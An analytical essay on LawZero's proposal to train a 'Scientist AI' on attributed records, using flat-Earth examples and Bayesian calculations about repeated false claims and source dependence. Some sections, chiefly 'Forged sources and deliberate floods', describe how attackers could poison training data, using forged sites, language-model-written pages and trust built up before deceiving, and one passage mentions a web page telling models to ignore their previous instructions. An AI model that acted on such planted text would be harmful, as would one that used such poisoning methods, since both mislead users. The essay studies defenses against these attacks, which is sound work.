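Bengio and colleagues' example of a communication act is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true if the FAQ contained that statement, even if the Earth is not accelerating upward. The model has to judge the claim itself from the rest of the data. Bengio and colleagues expect it to give the claim a negligible probability because so much other evidence conflicts with it.

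The source, venue and time let the model give more weight to reliable sources. The time also rules out some explanations, since a post from 2025 can't have caused an article from 2019.

Factual syntax, the wording reserved for statements about the world, expresses observations as well as hypotheses whose probability the model has to estimate, such as "The Earth is accelerating upward." A statement in factual syntax is therefore not necessarily true. The model has to accept it only if it is in the dataset as an observation.

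The separate wording also lets people ask the finished model two kinds of question. They can use factual syntax to ask whether the Earth is flat, or the wording for communication acts to ask what a forum user would write about it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might accept only factual questions.

The mathematics shows how much depends on putting each text in the right category. Each statement s has a variable v_s, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The dataset D_n = (x₁, …, x_n) is a list of n statements, each observed to be true. The model should approximate

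P_n(y) = P₀(y | D_n)

where P₀ gives the probabilities before any data and P_n(y) is the posterior, the probability of y after taking all the records into account. It follows that P_n(x_i) = 1 for every record x_i, so an ideal model is certain of everything in its dataset.

This certainty does no harm for a communication act, because the model is certain only that the FAQ contained the sentence and can still assign any probability to the sentence being true. But if a false claim enters the dataset as a factual observation, the ideal model is certain of the falsehood, and no other evidence can lower the probability. Communication acts are the safer default because the opposite mistake is much less serious. If a correct measurement enters as something a laboratory reported, the model can still work out that it is probably right.

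### Four conversions

The following invented texts show how the rules would work in practice.

| Original text | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post: "The Earth is flat and NASA fakes the photos." | User level_horizon wrote on the forum Open Skies on February 4, 2025: "The Earth is flat and NASA fakes the photos." | Communication act |
| A news story: "A user named level_horizon told the forum that the Earth is flat." | The Daily Courier wrote on February 9, 2025: "A user named level_horizon told the forum that the Earth is flat." | Communication act |
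| A textbook sentence: "The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles." | The textbook *Basic Geodesy* (second edition, 2019) states: "The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles." | Communication act |
| A satellite log: "Echo received after 8.91 ms." | The satellite's radar altimeter measured an echo delay of 8.91 milliseconds at 14:02:07 UTC on February 4, 2025. | Factual observation |

The news story makes a claim about what the forum user wrote, not about the shape of the Earth. If the reporter invented the quotation, the record is still true, because the newspaper did print it. If the corpus also contains the original post, that post has its own record, and the two records support each other about what the user wrote.

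The textbook sentence and the forum post are converted to the same form, although only the textbook is correct. Nobody has to judge whether a text is true to convert it. The wording of the records doesn't show which claim to trust, so the model has to infer this from the sources and from how well each claim fits the other records.

The satellite record contains only the delay. Someone has to multiply half the delay by the speed of light and correct for the atmosphere to get the distance to the surface, about 1,336 kilometers. That distance could be recorded as another factual observation, the output of a computation. "The Earth is round" doesn't belong in the record because it is a conclusion drawn from many such distances.

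The flat-Earth claim in the FAQ shows why this restraint is useful. An accelerometer at rest on a table reads 9.8 m/s² upward, which fits both ordinary physics and the idea that the ground is accelerating toward the sky. Recording that "gravity pulls objects toward the center of a round Earth" would settle the question in advance, whereas recording only the reading would leave the model to compare the two explanations using other measurements, such as the small differences in gravity between the equator and the poles.

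Contextualization would turn the 9,020 flat-Earth texts in the frequency calculation into true records. The word "flat" would still follow "The Earth is" 9,020 times, but each time after the writer's name instead of in factual syntax. An ideal predictor would therefore learn to expect "flat" from these sources. Experiments are needed to test whether a real model would keep the claim out of its factual answers.

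### Texts that are hard to convert

Many sentences make no claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a record, but Bengio and colleagues point out that "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can. The same applies to commands. If a web page contains a command for any model reading it to ignore its previous instructions, the record states that the page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against such hidden commands, because the model treats them as something somebody wrote, not as orders.

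In reply to a possible objection, they convert "Red is the best color" to "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color,'" but elsewhere they suggest "Yoshua prefers the color red over others." The first version is safer because it is true if he said the words, while the second also requires that he meant them. The second may also be unsuitable as a record by their own rules, because they class people's thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and a preference seems to belong with these.

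This reply is part of their answer to the philosophical worry that the scheme must assume either that disputed moral claims have a definite truth value or that they don't. They argue that everyone can agree that a person said "torture is wrong," whatever their view of the status of moral claims. So the scheme can record the statement without taking a side. They don't promise that the model would arrive at moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false.

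Sarcasm shows why exact quotation matters. Suppose someone writes, "Sure, the Earth is flat, and my cat is an astronaut." A record that quotes those words is true, but a record that the writer claimed the Earth is flat is false, because the writer is joking and expects readers to know it isn't. *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the act of saying something and what a speaker does by saying it, such as asserting a claim. A pipeline can record the words directly, but it has to interpret the text to identify what the writer was doing with them.

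Fiction has the same problem. In Terry Pratchett's novel *The Colour of Magic* (1983), the world is a disc carried by four elephants on the back of a giant turtle. Pratchett did write this, but he made no claim about the real Earth. The definition lets a pipeline omit the label "claim" in such cases, and the venue could show that the text is a novel. But Bengio and colleagues don't discuss fiction or sarcasm, or explain how software would recognize them. A mistake would affect what the model learns, because the system has to assess whether a claim is true whenever a record presents it as an assertion.

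Other texts assume a falsehood without stating it. "How do airlines hide the ice wall from passengers?" is a question, so the record would be that somebody asked it. But the question makes sense only if there is an ice wall at the edge of the Earth. The rule about considering whether a claim is true applies only to what a text asserts, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will examine this assumption. The system may examine it anyway, because it can propose explanations for a text beyond the required one. The lack of a guarantee could matter a great deal, since the documents that Slocum and colleagues used to plant false beliefs worked by treating the claims as true.

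Anonymous text doesn't identify the agent that the record is required to name. In his talk, Bengio suggested attributing the statement to the website and date instead. This keeps the record true but makes it less informative, because the records for a thousand unsigned posts on one site would look the same whether the posts came from a thousand people or from one.

Copied text causes a similar loss. Each article that the Pravda network republished would become a true record of what the republishing site published. The times would show which copy came first, but the definition doesn't require a record to include where the text was copied from. Most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites, so its records would also name other sources. The model could then mistake one government's statement for the independent views of many publishers.

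Quotation within quotation is easier in principle. Fornasiere and colleagues open their introduction with a remark about preferring one true cause to the kingdom of Persia. They credit it to Democritus, as quoted by Dionysius of Alexandria, as quoted by Eusebius. A pipeline can observe only that their essay contains the line with this credit, not whether Eusebius quoted Dionysius correctly, whether Dionysius quoted Democritus correctly, or whether Democritus said it. A record that simply named Democritus as the speaker would make an ideal model certain of all three.

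### How it differs from other methods

Filtering deletes text that developers consider false or harmful. They have to decide what is false before training, and the model can't learn anything from the deleted pages, including what flat-Earthers believe. With contextualization, developers keep the pages and identify where each statement came from, which is usually easier to check than whether it is true.

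Developers can also label documents by quality, for example by putting "low quality" at the top of a flat-Earth page. A model could learn from such labels that some pages are less trustworthy, but a single grade for a whole document doesn't show who said what. A well-written history of flat-Earth societies might deserve a high grade and still quote dozens of false claims.

Another option is to put each document's web address before its text. This gives the model part of the same information, because the address identifies the venue. But a flat-Earth page still contains "The Earth is flat" as a plain statement, and training still rewards the model for predicting those words. The address also applies to the whole page, so it can't separate a reporter's words from those of the people quoted. Most importantly, this format has no separate wording for facts, so somebody who wants to know the Earth's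 shape would have to choose a trustworthy address and have the model predict the text of a page there.

Knowledge graphs come closest to contextualization. They store information as links between things, such as a link meaning "painted" from Leonardo da Vinci to the *Mona Lisa*, and they can also record who made a claim without endorsing it. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that the truth of "according to X" and the truth of the claim are independent, so there are four possible combinations:

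| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The attribution is right** | According to Giorgio Vasari, Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* | According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC |
| **The attribution is wrong** | According to Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica* | According to Albert Einstein, the Earth was created in 4004 BC |

Contextualization protects the model from Ussher's claim, but not from either of the wrong attributions. Both would be false as records, and an ideal model would be certain that Vasari wrote about Picasso's *Guernica*, even though he died three centuries before Picasso was born. Asked about data poisoning, Bengio said that developers need to secure the pipeline and check that text really comes from the web page it names. That would not detect a page that misquotes someone, so such a page should have its own record that names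 it as the source.

Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, stores every claim with its source and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. It can also state a claim a second time without attribution, which presents it as fact. The attributed form resembles a communication act, and the unattributed form resembles factual syntax. The main difference is in how a claim moves from the first form to the second: Wikidata leaves the software that uses the graph to interpret an informal rank, while LawZero's design keeps the claim attributed in the data and has the model estimate its probability.

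Vitali and Pasqual criticize knowledge graphs for treating all attributions alike. "X proves," "X believes" and "X supposes" imply different degrees of commitment, and a neutral "according to X" doesn't show the difference. A communication act could also omit it, since the definition requires only that somebody uttered something. Keeping the exact words would preserve the difference whenever the speaker expressed it.

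One puzzle has discouraged people from building software that reasons about attributed claims. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Contextualization software could make this mistake when paraphrasing. If a flat-Earther writes that soldiers guard the ice wall, an editor who takes the wall to be the coast of Antarctica might record that the flat-Earther claims soldiers guard that coast, though the flat-Earther never said so.

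### Errors and cost

Bengio and colleagues don't give a complete algorithm for contextualization. Training corpora are too large to process by hand, so software would have to do the work, and it would probably need to be a language model to separate speakers, find quotations and recognize claims. That model would itself have learned from ordinary text, but any falsehoods it learned should matter less here because it can choose the form of a record from its source, without judging whether the Earth is flat.

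They acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors. They recommend checking the data for suspicious observations and, where safety is at stake, having the system express more uncertainty or decline to answer. But even a low error rate can produce many errors when a false claim is repeated often enough. If the software mistakenly put 0.1% of the 9,020 flat-Earth texts into factual syntax, about nine observations would state that the Earth is flat. Few of the accurate texts would directly contradict these errors, because the default would turn nearly all of those texts into communication acts. A check for conflicting observations might still catch the errors, because they contradict the satellite measurements. On an obscure topic with no measurements, the check would have nothing to compare such errors with.

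An attacker would have a strong reason to try to cause such errors, for example by making a false claim look like an instrument's output. Bengio and colleagues say contextualization partly protects against planted text, but they don't rule out attacks on the contextualization software.

They don't estimate what the conversion would cost. Slocum and colleagues gave prices for generated documents that work out to $4 per million tokens, or 80 cents with a cheaper model. At those prices, rewriting the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 would cost roughly $1.6 million to $8 million. Newer models train on much more text, and careful checking would add to the cost.

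Training could also require more computation. If each sentence of 20 tokens gained another 20 for its source, venue and time, the corpus would double in length. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization only adds information, so a model with the same computing power should in principle be able to predict text as well as an ordinary language model. They haven't tested this, and it holds only if the records keep the original words. After training, any new document the system looks up would need the same conversion before the model could use it.

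### Who decides what is a fact

Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact in factual syntax. This is hard to justify by their own definition, because the sentence is a theory that explains a very large number of measurements, not a measured value, the output of a computation or a mathematically proven statement. They also say that scientific theories which people have communicated should count as communication acts, so that the model doesn't have to accept the current consensus. But they allow the pipeline's designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, so in practice the designers decide which statements are treated as facts.

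A strict rule would admit only readings, computations and proofs as factual. The model would then have to infer that the Earth orbits the Sun, just as it has to infer that the Earth is round. But even readings usually reach a corpus through people. Bengio and colleagues expect the factual observations to include results from medical studies, while Bengio's talk treats claims in scientific papers as communication acts, so a table of patients' blood pressures in a published paper could count as either. If a researcher made up the numbers, it would still be true that the paper reported them, but a record of them as fact would be false.

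Bengio acknowledged that the strict rule leaves little training data in factual syntax. His solution is to have the model estimate during training whether attributed claims are true, instead of loosening the rule so that more claims count as facts.

The history of stomach ulcers shows the risk of entering claims as verified facts too readily. For much of the 20th century, doctors explained ulcers mainly by stress, lifestyle and excess acid. Vitali and Pasqual recount how researchers identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as the cause in the early 1980s, and how later studies confirmed it. A designer in 1970 could reasonably have entered the older explanation as a verified fact. An ideal model would then have treated it as certain, and the new evidence could not have changed its answer. If the designer had instead entered the explanation as a claim from medical textbooks, the model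 could have revised it.

Designers may also make these choices in bad faith. A government that writes its country's news could build its own pipeline and enter official claims in factual syntax. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases from their argument by requiring that nobody has selected the data adversarially. Publishing the list of factual observations and the rule for admitting them would help a developer that wants others to trust its model, because outsiders could then look for claims that should have had a source.

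## Inferring what is true from who says it

Contextualization stops the dataset from presenting "The Earth is flat" as fact, but it doesn't supply the right answer. A model that learned only to predict attributed records could predict who calls the Earth flat and who calls it round, but would have no way to determine which claim is right. The second half of LawZero's proposal is therefore to have the model estimate whether each claim is true.

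Statisticians would call the truth of a claim a latent variable, meaning something they have to infer because it doesn't appear in the data. The shape of the Earth affects what sailors, airlines and astronomers write, so a model can infer the shape from their records. On many subjects, a model has little besides people's writing to work from. Bengio's examples in the 80,000 Hours interview were history, psychology and what people want, where people's statements are usually the only data and often contradict each other.

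In Bengio and colleagues' approach, whenever the model has to explain a record of somebody asserting a claim, it must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. According to Bengio, this forces the model to assign the claim a probability, though not to accept it.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

Two trained components share this work. The Predictor takes a statement, with or without some context, and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example output of 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030." The Explainer proposes other statements that might help explain the one in question. Only the Predictor assigns probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, argue that this division allows the generator to produce misleading arguments without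 compromising safety, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

Suppose the model is training on the invented forum post in which level_horizon wrote that the Earth is flat. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements. "The Earth is flat" must be one of them, and another might be "level_horizon belongs to a community that rejects mainstream astronomy."
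2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system draws true-or-false values according to those probabilities.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely the post would be if those values were correct.
4. The system repeats this with other values and other sets of statements, and averages the results.
5. Training adjusts the Predictor so that it explains the records better. This also changes the probabilities it gives to statements that no record confirms.

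Bengio and colleagues don't fully specify the training objective. They require only that it reach its minimum when the Predictor matches the ideal posterior. The Explainer can also help answer questions after training. The Predictor can answer in a single pass, which is fast but may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions, or average over explanations that the Explainer proposes.

Bengio said in the interview that a large number of flat-Earthers need not persuade the model that the Earth is flat. It fits better with everything else people know about the planet that flat-Earthers are a group with false beliefs, which people hold for all kinds of psychological and cultural reasons. He compared the model to a psychologist, who looks for the reasons behind a statement without necessarily believing it.

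The compulsory step does not guarantee this outcome, because it makes the Explainer propose "The Earth is flat," but nothing makes it propose a group. Unless the Explainer learns to propose groups, or the Predictor learns to allow for them without help, a flat Earth may be the system's best explanation for thousands of posts.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to dominate the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many statements. If a chemical compound has a certain property, for example, that explains why people report the property in many different contexts. But the single statement that the Earth is flat would also explain many posts. The model has to weigh that explanation against the alternative that the posts come from a group of people who say the Earth is flat.

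### Twenty sources that say "flat"

Bayes' rule for updating the odds of a claim is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose everything else in the data puts the odds of a flat Earth at one to a million, and twenty sources then call the Earth flat. Each was twice as likely to do so if the Earth is flat than if it is not.

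If the sources are independent, meaning that for a given shape of the Earth, what one source says doesn't change the probability of what another says, their likelihood ratios multiply. The combined ratio is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which raises the odds to about even.

Treating every source as independent would lead a model badly wrong when a falsehood is repeated many times. In the frequency calculation with 9,020 "flat" texts and 980 "round" ones, the best next-word predictor gave "flat" a probability of 0.90. Now suppose each text comes from an independent source, which says "flat" with probability 0.6 if the Earth is flat and 0.3 if it is round, and otherwise says "round." Each "flat" text doubles the odds of a flat Earth, and each "round" text multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The final odds are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ to one in favor of a flat Earth. A model that attributed every text correctly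 but ignored the links between sources would therefore be far more confident in the falsehood than a model that only copied frequencies.

Now return to the twenty sources and allow a 1% chance that they all belong to a group whose members call the Earth flat whatever its shape. Otherwise they are independent, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The likelihood ratio becomes

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6²⁰) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3²⁰) ≈ 1.004

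Twenty independent sources would rarely all say "flat," even if the Earth were flat (0.6²⁰ is about 0.00004). The 0.01 for the group is therefore by far the largest term in both the numerator and the denominator, and the odds remain about one to a million. The table shows how the result changes as the number of claims grows.

| Sources saying "flat" | Odds of a flat Earth if independent | Odds if they may be a group | Probability of the group |
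|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to a million | 1 to a million | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to a million | 2.0 to a million | 3% |
| 4 | 16 to a million | 7.7 to a million | 55% |
| 10 | 1,024 to a million | 1.6 to a million | 99.9% |
| 20 | About even | 1.004 to a million | Over 99.9999% |

The first four claims make a flat Earth more likely. Each claim from the fifth on makes it less likely, because a group is an easier explanation for so much agreement. Fornasiere and colleagues state that each declaration serves only to improve the model's understanding of the claimants. In this example, that describes a large flood of claims well, but not its first few pages.

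We can compare explanations by converting the same probabilities to bits, where a probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, as in file compression. An explanation's total is the bits for its assumptions plus the bits for the twenty claims given those assumptions. The explanation with the lowest total is the most probable.

| Explanation | Bits for the assumptions | Bits for the twenty claims | Total |
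|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat and the sources are independent | 19.9 | 14.7 | 34.7 |
| The Earth is round and the sources are independent | 0.0 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| The Earth is flat and the sources are a group | 26.6 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| The Earth is round and the sources are a group | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

If the sources are independent, a flat Earth and a round one require the same number of bits, which is why the odds came out about even. The assumption of a group adds 6.6 bits once, and the twenty claims then add no more.

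The 1% figure is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the probability of such a group is g, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/g, however many sources there are. Even if g were one in a million, the twenty claims would multiply the odds by only about 38. These sources could bring the odds to even only if the chance that they are a group were less than one in a million.

Agreement between unrelated groups is much more persuasive than agreement within one. Four claims multiply the odds by 7.7, so seven sets of four sources, each with a separate 1% chance of being a group, would multiply them by about 1.6 million. Those 28 sources could make a flat Earth more likely than not, while 20,000 sources in a single set could not. Modeling how sources depend on each other therefore protects against a flood of repeated claims, and attribution helps by giving the model information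 about that dependence.

### Estimating reliability and detecting copies

Independence has been central to the theory of testimony since the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. According to his jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With a probability of 0.6, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time. But if 100 of them copy the remaining voter, the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if the voters are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

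Condorcet took the voters' reliability as given, but a model learning from the web has to estimate how reliable its sources are, often without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their example, five anesthetists rated the fitness of 45 patients on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct ratings. The method starts with a rough guess at each patient's correct rating and uses it to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

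The method assumes that doctors make their errors independently, which a group can exploit. Suppose five sources answer the same questions and three of them always give identical answers. If the first guess is a majority vote, the three always win. The method then estimates their error rate as zero and counts the other two as wrong whenever they disagree, which makes the three look even more trustworthy in the next round. So learning reliability from agreement alone can strengthen the effect of a flood.

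*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) addresses this problem by looking for copying between websites. Its method relies on shared errors being much better evidence of copying than shared truths. For example, suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time and otherwise choose among ten equally common wrong answers. If they are independent, both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one always copies the other, these figures are 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1.25, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 50.

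By this standard, a shared answer of "flat" is weak evidence of copying, because there are few other wrong answers. With only one possible wrong answer, the factor drops from 50 to 5. A shared false sailing distance, or the same misquotation of a NASA engineer, would be much stronger evidence. The method also has to identify which answers are wrong while it looks for copying. If flat-Earth sites are a large majority, it could classify their shared errors as true and the accurate sites as probably copying each other.

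A claim's plausibility also affects how far to trust the person who makes it. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness who is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. In a simple example, the witness is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable at first, and an unreliable witness says "flat" half the time. If the odds of a flat Earth are one to a million, a witness who calls the Earth flat has about a two-in-a-million chance of being reliable. If a flat Earth were as likely as not, the same statement would leave that chance at 50%.

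In this model, a flat-Earth post is strong evidence about its author, which fits the idea that a language model trained on many such posts learns about the people who make the claim. But this depends on the language model already assigning a very low probability to a flat Earth. If it came to assign a very high probability instead, people who call the Earth round would lose credibility in the same way.

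### When false claims are the bulk of the data

Bengio and colleagues expect their model to give the flat-Earth claim a negligible probability because the claim is "incoherent with the bulk of the data." In the interview, Bengio appeals to everything people know about the planet, which suggests that "the data" includes evidence from other subjects as well as statements about the planet's shape. If only those statements counted, the argument would fail once the false ones outnumbered the true ones.

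In the calculation, the odds of one to a million stood for this other evidence. Bengio and colleagues want an ideal model to start with a broad, neutral prior, for example one that favors shorter descriptions. A flat Earth isn't obviously harder to describe than a round one, so the low odds have to come from flight times, eclipses, satellite measurements and other records. Text that only repeats "the Earth is flat" doesn't change these records, however often it appears, but a disciplined campaign could also publish false flight times and eclipse tables.

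The model could explain such a campaign as the work of a group. However, flat-Earthers explain the evidence against them in the same way, as a conspiracy among NASA, airlines and textbook writers. The limit of 1/g applies to accurate sources as well. The evidence still favors a round Earth because the conspiracy would have to include rival airlines, hostile governments and amateur astronomers, who have little reason to cooperate and could expose each other. To overcome this, a campaign would have to look like the work of many unrelated groups.

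Factual observations also provide some protection, because no amount of testimony can lower their probability. But they are a small part of the data, and a single measurement is rarely enough to settle a question. For example, to infer the planet's shape from a satellite's altimeter, the model must also know the satellite's orbit. It may know the orbit only from an engineering report, which is testimony.

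The share of false text in the training data determines a next-word predictor's answer, so adding more false text dilutes the accurate records. An ideal model avoids this problem because an eclipse record is equally strong evidence about the Earth's shape whether it is one of a thousand documents or one of a billion. But a real model has limited time to train, and if almost all of its training examples were false text, it might learn too little from the eclipse records to use them.

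The formal accuracy results don't remove the risk from a flood of false claims, because they compare the Predictor with the ideal posterior, not with the world. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior and show that, with enough training, it is rarely overconfident, for example by giving a claim a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90. But if the flood has made the posterior wrong, a Predictor that matches it perfectly will be wrong too. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data is insufficient, the prior is bad or the model's assumptions are wrong.

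### Subjects with only testimony

Some disputes have no equivalent of a satellite measurement. Suppose one school of historians says that twelve events happened at a medieval court, and another says that none of them did. The testimony is equally easy to explain whether the first school is right about everything or the second is. Training the model to explain the records therefore gives it no reason to choose between the schools, and the ideal posterior would stay close to the prior. A dated letter about one of the events could give the model a reason to favor one school, but only if it assumed that a school that is right about one event is more likely to be right about the others.

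Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the concern that factual syntax may not work in subjects where the model has rarely encountered it. They reply that the compulsory step gives the model practice in every subject, because the model must estimate the probability of a factual statement for every asserted claim. They also argue that such a statement gets its meaning from its many connections to other data, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. If the model gave the statement a hidden meaning, it would generally explain this other data less well.

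This reply is convincing for subjects with many links to measurements, but less convincing for the medieval court. Practice in producing probabilities doesn't show that the probabilities are right. The model could also learn to interpret "The king ordered the fire" as "The most respected historians say that the king ordered the fire." Where historians' statements are the only evidence, both interpretations would explain the records about equally well, so training would penalize the wrong one only slightly.

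Bengio and colleagues assume that factual syntax is useful in such subjects, but treat this as an assumption that researchers need to test. They suggest comparing a model's answers when the same claim is written in factual syntax and as a communication act, and checking that its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Consistency would not rule out the wrong interpretation, since respected historians can be consistently wrong. A stronger test would be to choose a subject where researchers know the answer, train the model on the testimony without the measurements, and check whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

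When the data only weakly support the meaning of a factual statement, Bengio and colleagues want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer. Bengio said in the interview that the system would also estimate how much to trust its own answers, and could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. For the twelve events, a probability near 50% would be honest but not very useful.

### Minorities that are right

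A small group that makes an unpopular claim may also be right. In the 18th century, many scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folk tales. After stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated the site. He collected accounts from people in different places and with different occupations, and found stones unlike the local rock across the area they described. His report helped persuade scholars that meteorites are real.

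Before Biot's visit, a model that allowed for groups might have treated the villagers much like flat-Earthers, as connected people who repeated an implausible story. If it had given a 10% chance that they would tell the story whether or not it was true, their testimony could have raised the odds at most tenfold. Biot's evidence could raise them further because his witnesses were less likely to have coordinated and the stones were physical evidence that anyone could examine.

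Bengio and colleagues' model would not have to accept the scientific consensus, and would give more probability to theories that better fit directly observed evidence. This would help a minority that has physical evidence, such as stones or laboratory results. It would do less for people who can offer only their word, such as witnesses to a massacre that a government denies. These witnesses may know each other and tell similar stories because they saw the same events, which could make them look like a group that would make the same claim even if it were false.

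Carefully modeling how sources depend on one another could also help these witnesses, because the majority's sources can be dependent too. The Chinese newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues collected followed government scripts, so a model that accounted for this would count hundreds of thousands of them as little more than one source. A model that accounted for dependence only among people with unpopular views would favor whoever can publish the most.

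### Forged sources and deliberate floods

The model needs accurate information about who wrote each text to recognize a group, but an attacker can falsify that information. One organization can register hundreds of websites, invent authors for them and spread publication over several years. If its pages appeared to come from seven unrelated groups, they could have the same effect as the 28 sources in the calculation. A false date could also make a copy look older than the original. An ideal model would treat that date as certain if a record gave it as the time of publication, but could still doubt it if the record gave it only as the date displayed on the page.

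Checking for shared errors would catch a careless forger, but a careful one could have a language model write every page differently, so that the pages agreed on the main claim without sharing unusual mistakes. The documents that Slocum and colleagues generated show that this would cost very little.

An attacker could also earn trust before abusing it. Suppose a set of sites publishes accurate weather reports and football scores for years, and the model infers that each site makes a false claim only once in a thousand times. If the model applied this error rate to every subject and treated the sites as independent, two of them claiming that the Earth is flat would raise the odds of a flat Earth from one in a million to about even. To prevent this, the model would have to estimate reliability separately for each subject and allow for the possibility that a site built its accurate record in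 order to deceive later.

Bengio and colleagues expect some protection against planted claims because a claim's truth is only one possible explanation for its appearance in the training data, and another is that somebody planted it. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out attacks that systematically change the data, and repeating a false claim many times is one such attack.

Their formal argument excludes adversarially selected data, meaning data that somebody has constructed so that a model trained on it will have a particular effect when people use it. They think such data would be difficult to select, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to arise by accident. The argument could still apply to a flood of claims from sincere flat-Earthers who aren't thinking about AI, but not to a campaign to change what AI models say. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the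 Pravda network is probably such a campaign.

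## Whether training keeps a claim tied to its source

An ideal predictor trained on attributed records would assign a high probability to "flat" when continuing a flat-Earther's sentence, but not when continuing a statement phrased as fact. A real network uses the same parameters for both. When training raises the probability of "flat" inside a quotation, it can also raise it elsewhere, unless the network has learned to treat the two wordings differently. The claim stays tied to its source only if this effect remains small, even after training on thousands of records that repeat the claim.

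LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment that measures the leakage. The available evidence comes from research with other aims. Much of that research started with already trained models, whereas the proposal requires training from scratch on attributed data only.

### Web addresses and other labels

Some developers already add source labels to pretraining text, mainly to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers put a line above each training text that gave its content type, language, domain and source. They first trained the model to predict both the line and the text, and later only the text.

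Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that labeling pages with their web addresses sped up training, while labeling them with quality scores, topic or format did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested the parts of an address separately and found that the domain alone helped, but less than the full address. The rest of an address usually describes the page's topic, so some of the benefit seems to come from knowing what a page is about rather than who published it.

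Training with labels can also make a model perform worse without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this with artificial text, which let the researchers control what the labels revealed. Labels improved results on tasks whose prompts were long enough for the model to infer what the label would have told it, but worsened results on tasks with shorter prompts. Fan and colleagues also found that web addresses improved performance on later tasks only when the prompts were longer.

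"What shape is the Earth?" is a short prompt with few clues about the kind of source that should answer it. In the earlier example, the model's answer depended on how much weight it gave to encyclopedia entries relative to forum posts. A model trained with labels that always identified the kind of text coming next might be worse at judging how to weigh them. LawZero's design partly avoids this problem because people would ask the question in factual syntax, which is itself a label. But the model would first have to learn what that label means, and few of its training records would use it.

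*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* prepares the model to work without labels by removing them for the last 10% of training. This would be a poor solution for a corpus flooded with a false claim. If the 9,020 flat-Earth texts were spread evenly through training, the model would train on the last 900 or so as plain statements, without labels.

*MAPLE* (2026) is closer to the proposal because it concerns questions with different valid answers in different places. Keeping geographic metadata in news text during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying the metadata with the question. This suggests that a model can learn to separate competing answers by where they came from. However, each answer is right for its own place, so the model never has to identify which source is wrong.

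### Citing a source and trusting one

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to cite the training document behind an answer. They generated 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people, such as where each person worked, and gave every document an identifier. They continued pretraining an existing model on these documents, then used some of them to teach it to answer questions and add the right identifier. Finally, they tested whether it could also cite the documents used only in pretraining.

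The model learned to cite the source documents for its facts reasonably well, and its ability to predict text did not suffer much. But it needed to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Putting the identifier only at the end of a document did not work for the held-out documents. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and citation became much worse when the model could attend from one document to another, because it linked identifiers to facts from neighboring documents. Contextualized records would need similar protection, or the model could learn to attribute a flat-Earther's claim to the astronomer in the next record.

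These models still asserted every claim they learned. When asked where Lora Johnston works, a model answers "Microsoft Teams" and adds an identifier for the source. Each fact also appeared in only one document, and nothing contradicted it. A model could therefore score perfectly on this test and still say that the Earth is flat, correctly citing the Flat Earth Society.

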